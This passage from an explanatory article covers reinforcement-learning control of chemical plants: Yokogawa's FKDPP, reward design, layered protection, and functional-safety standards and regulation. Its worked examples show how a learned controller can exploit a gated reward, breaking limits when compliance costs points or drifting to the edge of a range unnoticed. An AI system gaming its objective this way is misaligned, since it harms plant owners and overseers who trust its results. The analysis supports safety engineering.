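Here k is high when the new pair is close to stored pair i. Suppose one possible move is to open a valve by 1%, and two stored samples of that move have weights of 10 and 4. If their similarities to the present situation are 0.9 and 0.2, the estimated value is 9 + 0.8 = 9.8. The agent repeats the sum for every possible move and picks the move with the highest estimated value.

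*Factorial* refers to splitting up the action space. Four valves with five possible moves each have 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 joint actions, but only 20 single-valve moves. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) applies this idea, with a faster kernel approximation, to a simulated chemical plant. Valves in a real process affect each other, so the split has to account for this. Yokogawa and NAIST explain in *プラントの自動最適化運転に活用可能な強化学習技術を開発* (2018), their announcement of the algorithm, that they built in Yokogawa's knowledge of how control loops depend on one another.

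Yokogawa says that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials, far fewer than the 5,000 runs in the smart-factory experiments, but this number excludes the work around the trials. Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, note in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* that much of the time needed to set up reinforcement learning goes on adjusting its parameters by trial and error. In *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa says a full deployment can take up to one or two years. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), also from Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, give seven to eight months for conventional advanced process control in *Smart control, real impact*. Deployment is still slow despite the fast learning, because most of the time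 goes on modelling, checking and building trust.

### What is public about the reward

In Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara, the NAIST professor behind the algorithm, said, "The key to reinforcement learning is how the reward function is designed." The public accounts of the ENEOS project describe what the reward was meant to achieve but give no formula. Yokogawa's technical papers and patents disclose rewards only for other or unspecified plants, but they show some of the ways its engineers have considered turning specifications into rewards.

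The simplest comes from a laboratory rig. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used KDPP to control three water tanks stacked so that each drains into the next. The agent adjusted a valve feeding the top tank and had to hold the bottom one at 30% full. Its whole reward was

R = 0.1 · (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level of the bottom tank in percent. A level of exactly 30% earns 3 points per step, and an empty tank earns nothing. Each trial had 200 steps of two seconds, so 30 trials needed only 3 hours and 20 minutes of control, and the whole session took about four hours on the real equipment.

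| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| Learned, one sensor reading per step | Did not settle | 26.56% |
| Learned, four sensor readings per step | 82 seconds | 31.36% |

Both learned controllers had the same reward. The first failed because its observations included too little about how the water was moving. The second learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the water reached 30%. It settled much sooner than the PID controller but held the level less accurately. The reward does not explain this offset, since it is higher at 30% than at 31.36%. The cause may be incomplete learning or the coarse valve moves of 1 or 3 percentage points. The PID controller could probably have done better too, because the team tuned it with a method from 1942 that often causes overshoot.

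This reward has no term for energy or valve wear, so it would not be enough for the butadiene column. *Apparatus, Method And Storage Medium* (Takami, 2021), a Yokogawa patent application, describes one way to combine several requirements. It sorts measurements into two groups. The reward is zero if any measurement in the first group fails its condition, and otherwise rises or falls with the second group. Engineers could put product quality and liquid level in the first group and energy use in the second.

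With this gate, energy savings cannot make up for poor quality at the same moment, as they could in a weighted sum. But the gate does not make the conditions hard constraints. To see why, suppose the reward for a distillation column is 10 minus the steam flow in tonnes per hour while the level is in range, and zero otherwise.

- **The agent can trade over time.** At 4 tonnes per hour it earns 6 points a step, or 36 in six steps. If letting the level leave its range for one step allowed it to run on 2 tonnes per hour for the next five, it would earn 0 + 5 × 8 = 40.
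- **Breaking the condition can become attractive.** If cold weather pushed the steam flow to 12 tonnes per hour, staying in range would cost 2 points a step. Leaving the range would cost nothing.
- **The agent gets no guidance back.** A level slightly out of range and an empty column both earn zero.

Designers can avoid the second problem by keeping the reward positive whenever all conditions hold. The other two need a different remedy, such as a graded penalty outside the range or a separate limit on violations.

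A later patent, *Apparatus, Method and Computer Readable Medium for Evaluating an Operation Model* (Takami, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2024), lets operators set target ranges and derives the reward from them. The simplest version gives 1 point when the plant is within the ranges and 0 when it is not. Another combines an energy-saving index with the deviation in product quality, using two coefficients. These coefficients determine how much energy saving offsets a given deviation in quality, so choosing them raises the same difficulties as choosing weights.

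The same patent describes a second learned model that proposes target ranges from a production plan. It learns from the ranges that veteran operators chose. The model would automate part of the translation from specification to reward, but it would also copy any of the operators' bad habits.

The patent's approach to evaluation is more promising. Operators choose the measurements and target ranges for judging a trained controller, which may differ from those used in training. The system then compares the controller with a human operator on the same scale. For example, an engineer who trained a controller on energy and purity could also evaluate production volume, to check whether the controller had reduced it to improve the other two.

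### Fadhili and other deployments

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated FKDPP agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In such units, an amine solution absorbs the acid gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. The team trained the agents on a simulator, checked them and introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process.

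In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and electricity use by about 5%, with fewer manual interventions. The companies released these figures while they were still evaluating the system in detail. They did not give the baseline, the length of the comparison or any figures for the purity of the treated gas. Purity matters because a plant that has been cleaning its gas more than the specification requires can save amine and steam by moving closer to the limit. The owner may want this, but it leaves less room for error when the incoming gas changes.

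Other uses are smaller or less well documented. Gopalakrishnan told Purdum that a trial at a Japanese brewery shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240. Yokogawa (2023) also sells FKDPP as a service for small industrial controllers. Outside Yokogawa, appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* lets operators change the reward even after training, and reports that manual control fell from 20 days to less than one. Adjustable rewards make it easy to correct a bad weight, but every new setting may produce untested behaviour.

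The companies that sell or use these controllers supplied nearly all of the figures. They know their plants best, and ENEOS Materials is unlikely to have kept a controller for four years if it performed badly. But companies rarely announce disappointing deployments, so the published cases cannot show how often the approach succeeds.

Success in use also doesn't show how closely the reward matches the specification. The good results at Yokkaichi could come from an accurate reward, from a rough one that engineers had corrected with valve limits and months of review, or from one with a serious fault that the controller has never had an opportunity to exploit in that column. To distinguish these cases, outsiders would need the reward itself and measurements of things it leaves out, such as valve wear and effects on upstream processes.

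### Layers of protection at the plant

At Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials did not rely on the reward for safety. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier", as Sakura told the conference. Four kinds of protection surround it:

- **Rule-based limits** restrict what the controller can do.
- **Alarms** in the DCS alert operators to abnormal conditions.
- **Interlocks** and other safety systems stay active.
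- **Operators** can stop the AI and return to ordinary DCS operation.

The learned controller also runs on separate hardware. Donepudi and colleagues describe a dedicated station that sits above the DCS and exchanges data with it through a standard interface. If the station fails, the ordinary controllers and interlocks remain in place.

The last layer depends on people. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that staff still have to monitor the process from the control room. At this column, stopping the AI means somebody has to adjust the two valves by hand again. ENEOS Materials took on the project partly because experienced staff were retiring. After several years of automatic control, fewer operators may have the practice to take over in a difficult situation, so the plant needs to train operators for this.

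### Why safety rules stay outside the learned controller

Engineers could try to teach a controller every safety rule, but there are good reasons to enforce the important ones separately.

A fixed safety function is much easier to test than a learned controller. The curing oven's temperature switch has one input and one threshold, so an engineer can heat the sensor and see whether the power goes off. The better of the two learned controllers for the water tanks had 24 inputs, which would give 10²⁴ combinations even if each input had only ten distinguishable values. Some learned controllers also change whenever engineers retrain them, which makes earlier tests less relevant.

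Operating experience cannot easily fill the gap. If a system has run for a time T without a dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3/T, at 95% confidence. Four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.75 dangerous failures a year. The column would have to run for 300 years without a dangerous failure to show that the rate was below one in 100 years. Many identical columns could accumulate those years of operation sooner, but only if they ran the same policy in similar conditions.

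With separate protection, the controller alone doesn't have to be proven highly reliable. Suppose an oven's controller fails and lets the oven overheat once in 10 years, and an independent cut-out fails to respond to 1 in 100 of these events. The oven then exceeds its limit once in 1,000 years on average, although each device is far less reliable on its own.

This calculation depends on independence. Suppose the controller and the cut-out share a thermometer, and a faulty thermometer causes 5% of the controller's failures. In those cases the cut-out does not respond either. The yearly rate becomes

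0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006

or once in about 170 years. A single shared part has made the system six times as dangerous.

How often the oven exceeds its limit also depends on how often the controller triggers the cut-out. A controller that saves energy by running the oven close to its limit may trigger the cut-out once a year instead of once every ten years. The oven would then exceed its limit once in 100 years, even though the cut-out had not changed. Engineers who install a learned controller therefore need to repeat the plant's hazard analysis, because the old one was based on a different way of operating.

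### Functional-safety standards

International standards set out this reasoning in detail. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only in rare emergencies, SIL 1 allows an average probability of failure of up to 1 in 10, SIL 2 up to 1 in 100 and SIL 3 up to 1 in 1,000. The oven's cut-out would be at the upper limit for SIL 2.

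IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. It requires engineers to consider how likely the control and safety systems are to fail together, and normally to keep them separate. Engineers also may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to the standard's safety requirements.

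This rule makes it easier to introduce a learned controller. The plant's safety case already allows for occasional failures of ordinary control, so engineers can use a neural network without proving that it will never fail. They must still show that it does not create new hazards, fail more often than assumed in the analysis, or interfere with the safety systems.

Putting a learned model inside a safety function is much harder than using one outside it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies each use of AI by its role, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on one. It separately classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards are enough to assure it and, if not, whether additional methods would be.

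Under this scheme, a controller like the one at Yokkaichi is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, for example by triggering interlocks more often. If the controller were completely separate from the safety function, it would fall into the lowest category of concern. The technical report contains no requirements, so manufacturers cannot claim to comply with it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is intended to add requirements, guidance and examples.

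### European law and guidance for operators

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, manufacturers must involve an independent assessment body in certifying safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to learned safety functions built into a machine. This requirement does not cover a learned controller that only optimises production while conventional devices provide the safety functions.

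The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a safety function that keeps learning in use, but it is less obvious whether it covers a network that stopped learning before delivery. A manufacturer can avoid the question by keeping learned models out of safety functions.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, builds on product laws of this kind. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product and the product law requires an independent assessment. AI systems used as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are also high-risk. High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the original text is useful for understanding the reasoning but is not a reliable guide to current duties or deadlines. Neither law governs how the plants in Japan and Saudi Arabia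 operate.

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies issued non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and to plan for the AI's failure, so that the plant can continue safely without it. They also strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. ENEOS Materials followed most of this approach with its six-month review and its option to return to ordinary control, but it went beyond the agencies' cautious default by letting the controller set the valves without approval for each move.

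### Faults within the limits

Outer protection works only for hazards that somebody has identified and can measure. An interlock on the oven's air temperature does nothing if the parts overheat while the air stays below 200 °C. Engineers use a hazard analysis to look for such gaps, but they base the analysis on experience with earlier controllers. A learned controller that moves valves in ways the operators had not thought of may reach combinations of conditions that the analysis left out. Shields have the same weakness when their model of the plant is incomplete.

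Protection systems do not affect how well the plant runs within the limits. If the oven's reward gives full credit between 175 and 185 °C and deducts points for energy use, the controller will tend to stay just above 175 °C. No alarm sounds, and every record shows compliance. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the parts are slightly undercured, and the factory learns of it when customers complain about the coating.

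Wear can build up in the same way. An operator who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes makes at most 96 moves a day, while a controller that acts once a minute could make 1,440. Each move would be small and permitted, but the valve might need replacing years earlier. The controller would take this into account only if the reward included valve movement or engineers limited that movement.

Safety systems can hide a faulty reward. If a fallback program like the ones at the heating network and the cooling plants performs well, the plant's overall results look good even when the learned policy performs poorly. Interlocks can also disrupt production, since an emergency stop can ruin a batch and take hours to recover from, so a controller that often triggers them may be safe and still fail its specification.

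Engineers can learn from this weakness by recording every alarm, blocked action, interlock trip and manual takeover, along with the action the controller had selected. A cluster of these events suggests that the reward does not reflect one of the plant's rules, or that the rules conflict, as some did at the cooling plants. Faults within the limits trigger no such events, so engineers have to measure quality, wear and waste separately and compare them with their levels before the learned controller took over.
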